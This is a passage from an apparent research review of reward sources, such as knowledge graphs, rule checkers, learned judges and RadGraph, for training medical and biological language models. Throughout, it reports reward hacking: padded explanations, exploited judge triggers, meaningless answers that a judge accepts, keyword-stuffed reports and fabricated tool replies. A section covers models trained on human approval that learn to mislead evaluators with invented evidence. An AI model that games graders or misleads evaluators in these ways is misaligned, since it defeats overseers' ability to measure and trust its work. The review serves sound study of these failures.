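For example, suppose a graph rejects 40% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. Correct answers then average 0.60 and wrong ones 0.05, so J is 0.55, and the model should learn at roughly half speed. A lenient judge that rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 40% of wrong ones has the same J, but it would probably train the model less well. In a programming experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model trained with error-free grading scored 20.8. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most grading errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were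 false positives.

Some models can tolerate a lot of random error. In another experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, which lowers J to 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But a different model collapsed when they reversed the rewards on only 30% of questions, so J is a rough guide even for the errors it was designed for.

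### Gaps in a graph are not random

A graph that lacks the link between empagliflozin and heart failure rejects that answer every time. If each question has one correct answer, the 40% of rejections in the example are concentrated on the questions whose answers are missing:

| Questions | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the graph (60%) | 0% | 5% | 0.95 |
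| Answer missing (40%) | 100% | 5% | −0.05 |
| All | 40% | 5% | 0.55 |

The model would learn the covered questions at nearly full speed. On the others it would usually learn nothing, because every answer would score 0. Occasionally the graph would accept a wrong answer, and if that were the only answer accepted in a group of four, GRPO would give it an advantage of +1.73. Longer training wouldn't help with the uncovered questions, although a reader looking only at the overall J would expect it to.

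The effect of a checker's errors on training depends on whether the model can reproduce them. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive, a wrong answer that the checker accepts, exploitable if the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. In one controlled experiment on arithmetic, a model trained with a correct checker reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker also accepted any answer containing a particular irrelevant word, accuracy fell to 0.6%. When the trigger was a stock opening phrase instead, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

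Errors tied to particular questions do less damage. Gupta and Joshi describe faulty program tests that inflated the training reward by about eight points but left accuracy on new problems unchanged. In another study, wrong answer keys based on a model's own mistakes lowered performance by 1.5 points when they affected 10% of questions and by 9.8 points when they affected all of them. A false triple about one drug should behave like these errors, because it can't raise the model's reward on questions about other drugs. A weakness in the formula that turns the graph into a score is more dangerous, since the model could exploit it on every question.

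### Rules and learned judges under training

Rule-based checkers that compare an answer with a key mostly make the safer kind of error, which is to reject a correct answer. The ones Huang and colleagues tested did this often but accepted almost no wrong answers. These rejections still make training less effective. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model averaged 51.8 when trained with an ordinary checker and 54.5 when the researchers corrected the false negatives.

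Huang and colleagues passed the answers that the rules had rejected to a small language model, to look for correct ones. With an off-the-shelf judge of 1.5 billion parameters, the trained model's average score on mathematics tests rose from 55.0 to 57.3, and training took about a quarter longer. After they fine-tuned the judge, it found 62% of the correct answers among those the rules had rejected, up from 49%, and its precision also rose.

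Training with the better judge gave worse results. After about 450 iterations, the judge's rewards rose sharply, while GPT-4o's reference scores for a sample of the model's answers fell. The model had learned to give certain meaningless answers that the judge accepted. Its best average was 55.6, barely above the result with rules alone, and its accuracy later collapsed.

The off-the-shelf judge may have stayed accurate only by luck. When Huang and colleagues tested it with 13 kinds of deceptive answer, it accepted many of them, but the 7-billion-parameter model in training never found these weaknesses. They suspect the model wasn't capable enough. The same caution applies to the graph rewards of Yan and colleagues and of Kansal and Jha, who trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A judge that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning held up better, and its reward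 stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

Rubrics depend on a judge too, and Gupta and Joshi report a medical example. As training with a weak judge went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had got wrong rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge. Even so, judges who compared the answers without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4% of prompts, so a better judge can't correct for a rubric that rewards the wrong things.

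Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it uses rules or a model. One rule-based checker was meant to test whether models could infer a general rule from examples, but it tested only whether they labelled the examples correctly. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one model listed the labels without inferring a rule. A graph reward that counts names in a chain of reasoning is also rule-based, and it too measures a substitute for what its designers want.

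### Rewarding a model for citing enough

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tests several such substitutes on an access-control task where the true score can be calculated exactly. A short list of rules allows or blocks each request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out which features settle each decision. A 4-billion-parameter model explains the decision by citing features. Its true score combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) with recall (how much of a complete reason it cites), minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision.

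The researchers trained the model for 150 steps on the true score and on seven kinds of faulty reward. The model started at 0.731. Where the table has two figures, they ran the training twice.

| Reward used in training | True score afterwards | Features cited, early → late |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 → 3.9, 4.0 → 3.8 |
| Whether the cited features suffice | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 → 7.5, 5.1 → 8.6 |
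| Recall without precision | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
| Decision only | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 |
| True score with 15% random error per feature | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 → 4.3, 3.9 → 4.5 |
| One access rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | 5.0 → 3.3, 4.1 → 4.5 |
| Similar features merged | 0.844, 0.806 | 6.2 → 4.2, 4.0 → 5.4 |
| Language model finds the cited features | 0.865 | 5.3 → 4.2 |

The sufficiency reward taught the model to pad its explanations, because a list of all ten features is always enough to determine the decision. On new requests, those explanations averaged 0.940 on the faulty measure, while their true score fell. Rewarding recall alone had the same effect. Rewarding only the decision taught the model nothing in 137 of the 150 steps, because it nearly always got the decision right and all its answers scored the same.

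The missing rule most closely resembles a gap in a knowledge base, and it did little harm because the faulty reward still ranked explanations in nearly the right order. That is encouraging for graph rewards, but deleting a rule changed only 2.3% to 10.1% of decisions, while the independently built graph that Yan and colleagues tried lacked almost half the relevant links.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the sufficiency experiment in ten more training runs, using different software and varying the model and settings. The reward lowered the true score every time, and by more than two standard errors in seven of the runs. The drops were much smaller, however, at 0.017 to 0.096 compared with 0.218 originally, and the researchers could not explain why. The padding itself seems robust, at least for small models on this task.

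### Does naming path entities invite padding?

Kansal and Jha's path reward also measures recall but not precision. It counts how many of the path's entities the model mentions and deducts nothing for mentioning others. Suppose two answers to a question with a four-entity path both choose the right option. One gives a focused argument that names three of the entities and no others, for a path reward of 1.2. The other mentions 40 diseases and drugs, including all four on the path, and gets the maximum of 1.5. With two answers per question, training would push the model toward the list at full strength, even though the rewards differ by only 0.3.

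Kansal and Jha say they added the repetition penalty to reduce this kind of exploitation. It stops the model from raising its score by repeating the same phrase, but a list of 40 different entities needn't repeat anything. The requirement to mention at least two path entities doesn't prevent padding either, and the cap only limits how much padding can add to the score. Answers can run to 1,792 text fragments, which leaves room for a long list.

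It isn't clear whether their model padded its reasoning, because they don't report how many entities it named or how long its answers were. High accuracy doesn't rule out padding, since a model can choose the right answer after a padded argument. One published answer, about the 17-year-old with bone cancer, says an anabolic steroid is occasionally used to treat asthma and warns about an anemia drug in carriers of a cancer gene. Neither remark helps answer the question, but one sample isn't enough to tell whether the model was padding or reasoning clumsily.

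In the same laboratory's next project, Stephen and Jha say that models commonly fail by writing longer and longer answers that happen to mention words from the path. They subtract up to 1 point as an answer approaches the length limit, which addresses padding more directly than a repetition penalty. *Repair Before Reinforce* (Fonseka and Jha, 2026) keeps Stephen and Jha's rule that only right answers earn path credit, but among right answers, naming more of the path's entities can still raise the score.

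*Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It gives every right answer full marks, whatever route the model takes, and gives only wrong answers partial credit for the path entities the model encounters. Padding therefore can't raise the score of a right answer, and a correct explanation of sildenafil isn't marked down for leaving out nitric oxide. Padding can still raise the score of a wrong answer, but never to the level of a right one.

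Arunkumar and colleagues recommend adding a precision term. If the path reward were the harmonic mean of precision and recall, the focused argument would score 0.86 and the list 0.18. But precision measured against a single stored path would also penalize good reasoning, because a physician has to name a rival diagnosis to explain why the patient doesn't have it. The lung-disease reward of Zeng and colleagues avoids this by accepting any claim that the graph supports, but a model could then pad its answer with true but irrelevant claims. An answer with six supported claims out of eight scores 0.75, and adding eight textbook facts would raise that to 0.875.

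Models that look things up in a graph during training have more ways to game the score. *KG-Hopper* (2026) rewards each query to the graph but caps the total so that the model doesn't send queries just to collect points. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that under PPO a model sometimes made up the graph's replies, and the network that predicts rewards couldn't tell them from real ones.

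RLKGF leaves less room for any of this because it scores only the disease the model names. The main risk is that the model learns to name diseases whose position in the graph gives them too high a score.

### Models that learn to convince people

Human approval can become a target in the same way. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training models on human approval makes them more convincing without making them more correct. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. The rewards were stand-ins for human approval. For the passages, they came from two reward models, one trained on evaluations of similar arguments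 and the other on chatbot users' general preferences. For the programs, the model was rewarded when its code passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators tended to write only a few simple ones.

| Reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
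| Two easiest program tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. Evaluators spent as long on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, so they had not become careless. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers, invented more plausible evidence, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. Training on true correctness instead made the models more accurate, and they misled people far less often.

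In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what the experiment shows after examining its code. They report that the software cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered, and that the reward models never saw the passages. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model, training on general preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

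The researchers who repeated the study reran only one of its three settings and used no human evaluators, and they still think that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original study remains good evidence that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained to be persuasive, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training on human feedback produces such a model when the reward source has the facts needed to check an answer. A physician who grades a treatment plan without seeing the patient's chart is in much the same position as the original study's reward models, which lacked some of those facts. Neither study tested physicians, who might notice more than online workers do in three minutes.

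### What the training record can't reveal

A rising reward looks the same whether the model is improving or exploiting an error. Suppose a graph accepts 60% of a model's answers at first, and 10% of those are wrong. Later it accepts 80%, and 40% of those are wrong. The average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.80, but the share of answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 54% to 48%.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that if the training record contains only the reward source's own verdicts, no analysis of it can show whether the source accepted wrong answers. If the source accepts the same answers in a case where all of them are correct and a case where some are wrong, training proceeds identically and leaves the same record. The proof assumes that the source never rejects a correct answer. Knowledge graphs often do, but that only adds to the possibilities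 the record can't distinguish.

Outside checks of correctness can distinguish right answers from wrong ones that receive the same score. Moya and colleagues used labels for some of the accepted answers to correct the training, which reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers in their experiments, including one with a language model. The checks have to cover accepted answers. Fonseka and Jha had a language model look for invalid triples before reward training, but it examined only those behind questions their model had answered wrongly, so a false triple that their model had learned would have stayed in the graph.

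Correcting a badly exploited reward may take many checks. In the arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the researchers had to use a trusted checker on every second step to prevent collapse. If Kansal and Jha's 5,000 questions, with two answers each, needed checks at the same rate, physicians would have to judge 5,000 of the 10,000 answers, which would take more than 800 hours at ten minutes per answer. Detecting the problem takes much less work. Physicians could check 200 accepted answers in about 33 hours, and repeating this at a few points in training would show whether the share of wrong answers was growing.

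## What side-by-side studies of reward sources show

Researchers can compare reward sources fairly by training a copy of the same model on each source and giving every copy the same test. Some groups in biology and medicine have come close to this, but they compared knowledge bases with experimental results, AI judges and other automatic scores, not with human ratings.

### Three rewards for one biology model

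Biologists often study a gene by knocking it down (reducing its activity) and measuring which other genes become more or less active. *rbio1* (Istrate, Milletari and colleagues, 2025), from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, trained a language model to predict the results. A typical question asks whether knocking down the gene AARS in a liver cancer cell line would change the activity of another gene, ATAD2B. The model, built on Qwen2.5-3B, reasons in writing and answers yes or no. During training, GRPO compares four answers to each question.

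The researchers tried three sources of reward. With experimental data, an answer scores 1 if it matches the laboratory result and 0 otherwise. With a learned predictor, the reward is a probability from a small neural network, which they trained on results from three cell lines and used to predict results in a fourth. The third source is the Gene Ontology. It doesn't record what happens when somebody knocks down a gene, so a program can only compare what it records about the genes with what the model writes about them. Istrate and colleagues did this in three ways:

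- Text overlap: the model marks the facts it considers relevant, and the program measures how many words and word sequences they share with the ontology's descriptions.
- Keywords: the program calculates the share of the ontology's keywords that appear in the model's text. Mentioning four out of five scores 0.8, and extra words cost nothing, so this score invites the same padding as Kansal and Jha's path reward.
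- Likelihood: the program measures how probable the model itself finds the ontology's text, using the average logarithm of the probability of each fragment.

Suppose the ontology's text has three fragments, and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The likelihood score is (ln 0.5 + ln 0.2 + ln 0.1)/3, or −1.54. If the probabilities rise to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, the score rises to −0.61. The aim is to reduce hallucination by making the model assign higher probabilities to accurate facts.

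The published formula for the likelihood score includes the ontology's text but not the model's answer. Taken literally, it would give all four answers to a question the same score, which would give GRPO no training signal. The program presumably calculates the probability of the ontology's text given the model's answer, so an answer that recalls the right biology makes that text more likely. Even then, none of the three scores checks whether the model's yes-or-no answer is correct.

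### What the ontology reward added

The test, PerturbQA, uses laboratory results from four cell lines, so it is independent of the ontology. The table gives results for the other two rewards with the full training data. The table also includes SUMMER, which gives a language model experimental data and facts from knowledge graphs when it answers, instead of training it with a reward.

| Method | True effects found | Non-effects correctly rejected | F1 |
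|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 52.9% | 51.5% | 0.23 |
| Learned predictor as reward | 80.7% | 90.2% | 0.67 |
| Experimental data as reward | 82.7% | 93.9% | 0.75 |
| SUMMER | 62.6% | 97.2% | 0.70 |

These figures imply that only about one question in seven has a true effect. In 700 questions with 100 true effects, the model trained on experimental data would find about 83 of them and give 37 false positives. The model trained on the predictor would find 81 and give 59 false positives. The predictor is therefore a good substitute for experiments on a new cell line, although it had to learn from experiments on the other cell lines. With only a fifth of the data, the two rewards performed about equally, with F1 scores of 0.58 for experiments and 0.59 for the predictor. A random mixture of the two reached 0.65.

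Istrate and colleagues' charts of the ontology results show that training on the likelihood score alone helped the model find more true effects but also led it to accept more false ones. Because non-effects are so much more common, equal percentage increases in both add far more errors than correct answers. In the same 700 questions, finding another 10% of the true effects adds 10 correct answers, while wrongly accepting another 10% of the non-effects adds 60 false alarms.

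A model could produce this pattern by answering yes more often. The ontology reward encourages it to recall what the genes do, but doesn't correct it when it wrongly answers yes. Two genes with related functions may look connected whether or not one affects the other.

Models also did better when trained on the ontology first and then on experimental data or the predictor, rather than in the reverse order. The second stage restored the model's ability to reject non-effects, while adding the ontology reward last worsened a model already trained on experimental data. Istrate and colleagues conclude that developers should start with broad, noisy knowledge and refine the model with better data. Whichever reward comes last may also have the most influence, in which case it should be the one that checks the answer.

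The experiment supports using an ontology to prepare a model for a more direct reward, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because each reward had a separate set of questions, so a model trained on two rewards also saw more questions. The researchers combined only the likelihood score with other rewards, and text overlap or keywords might give different results.

### When biologists and automatic scores disagree

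No panel of biologists assessed rbio1's reasoning. For the protein model BioReason-Pro, 27 biologists compared versions trained with and without a Gene Ontology reward. They scored the version trained with the reward lower, while GPT-5.1 scored it higher.

The AI judge and the biologists agreed more than their totals suggest. Fallahpour and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 scored the rewarded version higher than the unrewarded one for reliability (7.56 against 6.92) and slightly lower for specificity (8.59 against 8.74). The biologists likewise noticed fewer fabricated claims and less detail about mechanisms in the rewarded version. But GPT-5.1's total averaged five scores, three of which measured correctness in the three aspects that the Gene Ontology covers. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how much weight to give detail.

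In their announcement, Fallahpour et al. describe the 27 biologists as colleagues. That working relationship could have made the biologists kinder to the model when they compared it with the UniProt database. It shouldn't have affected the comparison between the two versions, because the biologists didn't know which was which.

Other protein studies disagree about what reward training teaches. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Interleaved Tool-Call Reasoning for Protein Function Understanding*, found that this training mainly amplified superficial keyword patterns, added no new biological knowledge and generalized poorly. They argue that a model needs outside biological knowledge and computational tools to predict what a protein does.

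Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, reached a more favorable conclusion after training over 100 models on DNA, RNA and protein tasks. With longer supervised fine-tuning, models kept improving on familiar kinds of data, but their performance on unfamiliar data peaked early and then declined. Reward training after fine-tuning improved performance on both. On proteins from two species left out of training, the larger model's score rose by about 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the first reward-training checkpoint and the best one.

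The two findings may be compatible. Fan and colleagues criticised reasoning in text alone, while Fesser and colleagues connected their language models to a model of protein sequences and structures. A reward can teach a model to use biological information it already receives, but rewarding keyword matches can't supply information the model lacks. Fesser and colleagues varied the stages of training, not the source of the reward, and they ran each protein experiment only once. Their protein test also used recorded Gene Ontology annotations, so it would count a true but unrecorded function as an error.

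A larger project, *OwkinZero* (Bigaud, Cabeli and colleagues, 2025), turned data into an answer key, which avoided the need to compare text with an ontology. The researchers made over 300,000 drug discovery questions, mostly from measurements of tumors and of cells treated with drugs, using templates that experts helped design. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, trained on these questions, beat larger commercial models of the time. Training on a mixture of tasks raised accuracy further but made the written reasoning less faithful to the model's answers. The study shows how useful a large answer key can be, but the researchers compared their models with untrained and commercial ones, not with models trained on another reward.

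### Graph rewards for radiology reports

Radiology researchers have used graph rewards differently, mainly with RadGraph, a model trained on expert-annotated reports. RadGraph extracts the findings and body parts in a report and the relations between them. To score a new chest X-ray report, a program extracts a small graph from it and another from the radiologist's original report, then measures how well they match. The facts of the case therefore come from someone who saw that patient's X-ray, not from a general medical knowledge base.

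*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) averages three versions of the score. The simple version matches entities by their text and type. The partial version also checks whether an entity has relations leading from it, and the complete version checks the type of each relation and what it leads to.

Suppose the original report describes a "small left pleural effusion" (fluid around the left lung) and the model writes "small right pleural effusion". If RadGraph treats each word as an entity, three of the four match, so the simple score is 0.75. A radiologist would consider the wrong side a serious error, but it lowers the score no more than any other mismatched word would.

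*Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest comparison of rewards. The study trained the same 8-billion-parameter model, RadVLM, with GRPO, using four automatic scores as rewards. BERTScore measures similarity of meaning, and GLEU measures shared word sequences. RadCliQ combines RadGraph with other measures, including BERTScore and CheXbert, a program that labels 14 common findings. The table also includes GREEN, a language model's assessment of clinical errors, which the study didn't use as a reward. Higher scores are better.

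| Reward | RadGraph | CheXbert | GREEN | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 19.0 | 49.0 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 57.0 | 32.7 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 23.9 | 56.5 | 33.1 | 206 |
| GLEU | 25.3 | 56.0 | 33.7 | 209 |
| RadGraph alone | 20.1 | 34.1 | 23.5 | 93 |

Training on RadGraph alone cut the reports to less than half their original length and made them worse on the other clinical measures. It also improved the RadGraph score less than the other rewards did. This is partly because the researchers trained on the complete version of the score and reported the partial one, but training on GLEU, which doesn't use RadGraph, still raised the reported score by 6.3 points. Gundersen and colleagues regard the short reports as a strong sign that the model was exploiting the reward. RadGraph worked much better as one part of RadCliQ, where the other parts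 may have kept the model from gaining by leaving things out.

A model can also exploit RadGraph by stuffing a report with medical terms. *REVA-PO* (2026) gives an example of a barely readable report scoring higher than a clearer and more useful one, because RadGraph picks out medical terms even from ungrammatical text. Models trained on BLEU-4, which counts shared four-word sequences, did better on the other measures than models trained on RadGraph. Both the short reports and the strings of keywords earn credit for matching terms without describing the X-ray well.

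### What radiologists and other physicians preferred

Automatic scores can't show which of these rewards is best, because the models were trained to raise those same scores. Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026), in *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, also had physicians review the results. In their system, MARL-Rad, three models examine the left, right and central parts of a chest X-ray, and a fourth combines their findings into a report. The reward is an equally weighted sum of RadGraph, CheXbert and a measure of shared wording.

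| System | RadGraph | CheXbert | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B before training | 0.209 | 0.523 | 0.388 |
| One model trained on the reward | 0.299 | 0.502 | 0.377 |
| MARL-Rad | 0.316 | 0.556 | 0.398 |

With a single model, the reward raised the RadGraph score by 0.09, while GREEN, which wasn't part of the reward, fell slightly. MARL-Rad improved on all three measures, but GREEN rose by only 0.01. So the large gain in RadGraph probably overstates how much the reports improved.

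Six physicians then compared MARL-Rad's reports with the original ones for ten X-rays, without knowing which was which. Baba and colleagues don't describe the physicians as radiologists. The votes favored MARL-Rad only slightly, and both sets of reports got similar ratings for correctness and clinical usefulness. With 60 votes, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points even if every vote were independent, which votes on the same X-ray are not. The physicians also didn't compare MARL-Rad with the untrained model, so their votes don't show what the reward contributed.

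The physicians' votes do suggest that the metric is too strict. MARL-Rad's average RadGraph score was only 0.316 out of 1, yet the physicians liked its reports about as much as the originals. Two good reports can describe the same X-ray in different terms or mention different minor findings, and a score based on matching one of them will penalize the other. A missing triple in a knowledge base causes the same kind of false negative, but here the gap is in one radiologist's report.

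*CRIMSON* (2026) compares metrics directly with radiologists' judgments. Three radiologists who specialise in the heart and lungs rated two candidate reports for each of 100 cases on a scale from 1 (dangerous or completely wrong) to 5 (equivalent to the reference). CRIMSON, a metric that uses a language model as the judge, matched their preferences better than any other metric tested, and almost as well as the radiologists matched one another's. The researchers say they tested preferences partly because experts consider some errors much worse than others, so counting errors isn't enough.

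That is evidence of agreement, which doesn't necessarily make a metric good for training. Baba and colleagues cite an evaluation by 27 radiologists in the US and India in which clinical measures matched the radiologists' judgments better than measures of shared wording did. But in *REVA-PO* and in the comparison by Gundersen and colleagues, models trained with rewards based on shared wording got better automatic scores than models trained with RadGraph. The candidate reports used to test CRIMSON included randomly chosen and deliberately altered ones, but none from a model trained to raise its CRIMSON score, so training on CRIMSON could still expose weaknesses in it.

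### Ontology rules as a filter for training data

Knowledge bases can also improve a model without scoring its answers. *Evontree* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used two ontology rules to select medical facts that a model had produced, then fine-tuned the same model on text based on those facts. This is data curation rather than a reward, because the model learns to reproduce chosen text and its new answers are not scored.

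The program first asks the model for subclasses and synonyms of broad concepts such as "cell" and "virus". It then asks in several wordings whether each resulting statement is true and keeps those the model consistently accepts. The rules are:

- If x is a synonym of y, and y is a subclass of z, then x is a subclass of z.
- If x is a subclass of y, and y is a subclass of z, then x is a subclass of z.

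The program uses the first rule as a check. If the model accepts that "muscle fiber" is a synonym of "muscle cell" and that each is a kind of cell, the three statements support one another, and the program treats the two subclass statements as reliable. It uses the second rule to derive new facts from reliable ones. For example, if a skeletal muscle fiber is a kind of muscle cell, it must also be a kind of cell. When the model is unsure of a derived fact, the program adds it to the training material.

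This left 1,396 facts, of which two AI judges rated about 75% correct. When Tu and colleagues skipped the first rule's check, only 56% of the facts were correct. Checking for consistency therefore filters out some errors, but it can't catch them all, because a model can produce several false claims that are consistent with each other.

On three established medical question sets, which don't depend on the ontology rules, one version of the method raised Llama 3 8B's average score from 57.9% to 60.0%, and another raised it to 61.0%. A version that taught the facts through explicit chains of reasoning lowered it to 56.1%.

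Their other experiments make it doubtful that the facts caused most of the gain. Fine-tuning the model on its own answers to the same questions, without ontology facts, raised its score to 59.4%. Skipping the first rule's check, which made the added facts much less accurate, lowered the score only from 60.0% to 59.8%. Either the facts contributed little, or these exams are a poor test of whether a model has learned true facts.

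*OntoTune* (Liu, Gan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method from an overlapping group, comes closer to a reward. A model explains each medical term twice, once from memory and once with the term's definition, synonyms and parent concepts from SNOMED CT in the prompt. The researchers selected the terms for which the two answers differed most. They trained one version of the model to reproduce the answers written with SNOMED CT. They trained another on pairs of answers, with the SNOMED CT answer labelled as preferred, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

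No person or program judged which answer in each pair was better; the researchers assumed that the ontology had improved the answer. In results that Tu and colleagues reproduce, Llama 3 8B averaged 60.1% on the three question sets after learning to imitate the answers and 58.7% after learning from the preference pairs. After further fine-tuning for the tests, the scores were 65.8% and 66.1%, respectively. Learning from preferences had no clear advantage over imitation, perhaps because the rejected answers were often correct too, but less detailed.

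### The studies compared

The table compares these studies with those of Yan and colleagues, Kansal and Jha, and Khatwani and colleagues. It lists what each group used as a reward or instead of one, and who or what assessed the results.

| Study | Field | Reward source | Compared with | Was the test independent of the knowledge base? | Who or what judged the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues (RLKGF) | Diagnosis from symptoms | Graph of diseases and symptoms | AI feedback, fine-tuning | Partly: doctors made the diagnoses, but the main graph covers the same diseases | Match with doctors' recorded diagnoses |
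| Kansal and Jha | Medical questions | Answer key and graph path | Fine-tuning, other automatic rewards | No: same graph | Answer key |
| Khatwani and colleagues | Intensive care notes | Choice of a valid UMLS path | Fine-tuning, untrained models | Yes, for diagnosis and exam questions | Recorded diagnoses, answer key, a language model |
| Istrate and colleagues | Effects of knocking down genes | Experiments, predictor, Gene Ontology | One another, SUMMER | Yes | Laboratory results |
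| Fallahpour and colleagues | Protein function | Gene Ontology annotations | Fine-tuning | Only the biologists' assessment | 27 biologists, GPT-5.1 |
| Bigaud and colleagues | Drug discovery | Answer key, mostly from experiments | Untrained and commercial models | Partly: new genes or drugs from the same sources | Answer key |
| Gundersen and colleagues | Chest X-ray reports | RadGraph and three other scores | One another, fine-tuning | Partly: new reports, some measures not used as rewards | Automatic scores |
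| Baba and colleagues | Chest X-ray reports | RadGraph, CheXbert and shared wording | Untrained model, original reports | Yes, for the physicians' votes | Automatic scores, six physicians |
| Liu and colleagues | Medical questions | Assumed preference for SNOMED CT answers | Fine-tuning, other medical models | Yes | Answer keys |
| Tu and colleagues | Medical questions | None: two rules select training text | Untrained and other medical models | Yes | Answer keys |

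All ten studies are in medicine or biology. Liu and colleagues mention specialised models in other fields, such as LawGPT, trained on 500,000 legal documents, and BloombergGPT, trained on financial text. Those models learned from the text itself, so they provide no evidence about graph rewards. Results from medicine may not carry over to law, where a graph would have to record which court issued a decision and whether a later ruling overturned it, or to finance, where many facts soon go out of date. Chemistry may be easier, since a program can directly check some properties of a proposed molecule.

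### The missing comparison with human feedback

None of the ten studies trained one copy of a model on a knowledge-based reward and another on human ratings for the same task. Yan and colleagues compared a graph-based reward with AI feedback. Fallahpour and colleagues had experts assess the finished models, but didn't train a model on the experts' preferences. Istrate and colleagues liken their reward based on laboratory results to human feedback, but those results are measurements, not people's opinions of the answer.

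The closest study is an experiment by Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained models on written safety rules and on human ratings. It shows that these reward sources can be compared side by side, but the rules described how a chatbot should respond to a request, not medical or biological facts.

Paying physicians to judge the results of a medical comparison would be affordable. Suppose they compare answers from a model trained on a knowledge graph and a model trained on physicians' ratings, and prefer one model 55% of the time. Researchers would need about 780 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At ten minutes each, the comparisons would take 130 hours. Collecting enough ratings to train the second model would probably cost more.

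The available comparisons also use models that are weak by current standards. Yan and colleagues used models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, with GPT-4o-mini as the main AI judge. A current judge would know much more medicine, so the graph's advantage over AI feedback might shrink or disappear.

Better AI judges may help less when the answer isn't in any published text. On most of the question sets Bigaud and colleagues built, the public models of 2025 did little better than guessing, and many of the questions came from unpublished or very recent data. A newer model might infer more of the answers from general biology, but it can't recall a measurement that nobody has published. In such cases, a reward based on the measurements could remain better than an AI judge or a human rater who hasn't seen them.
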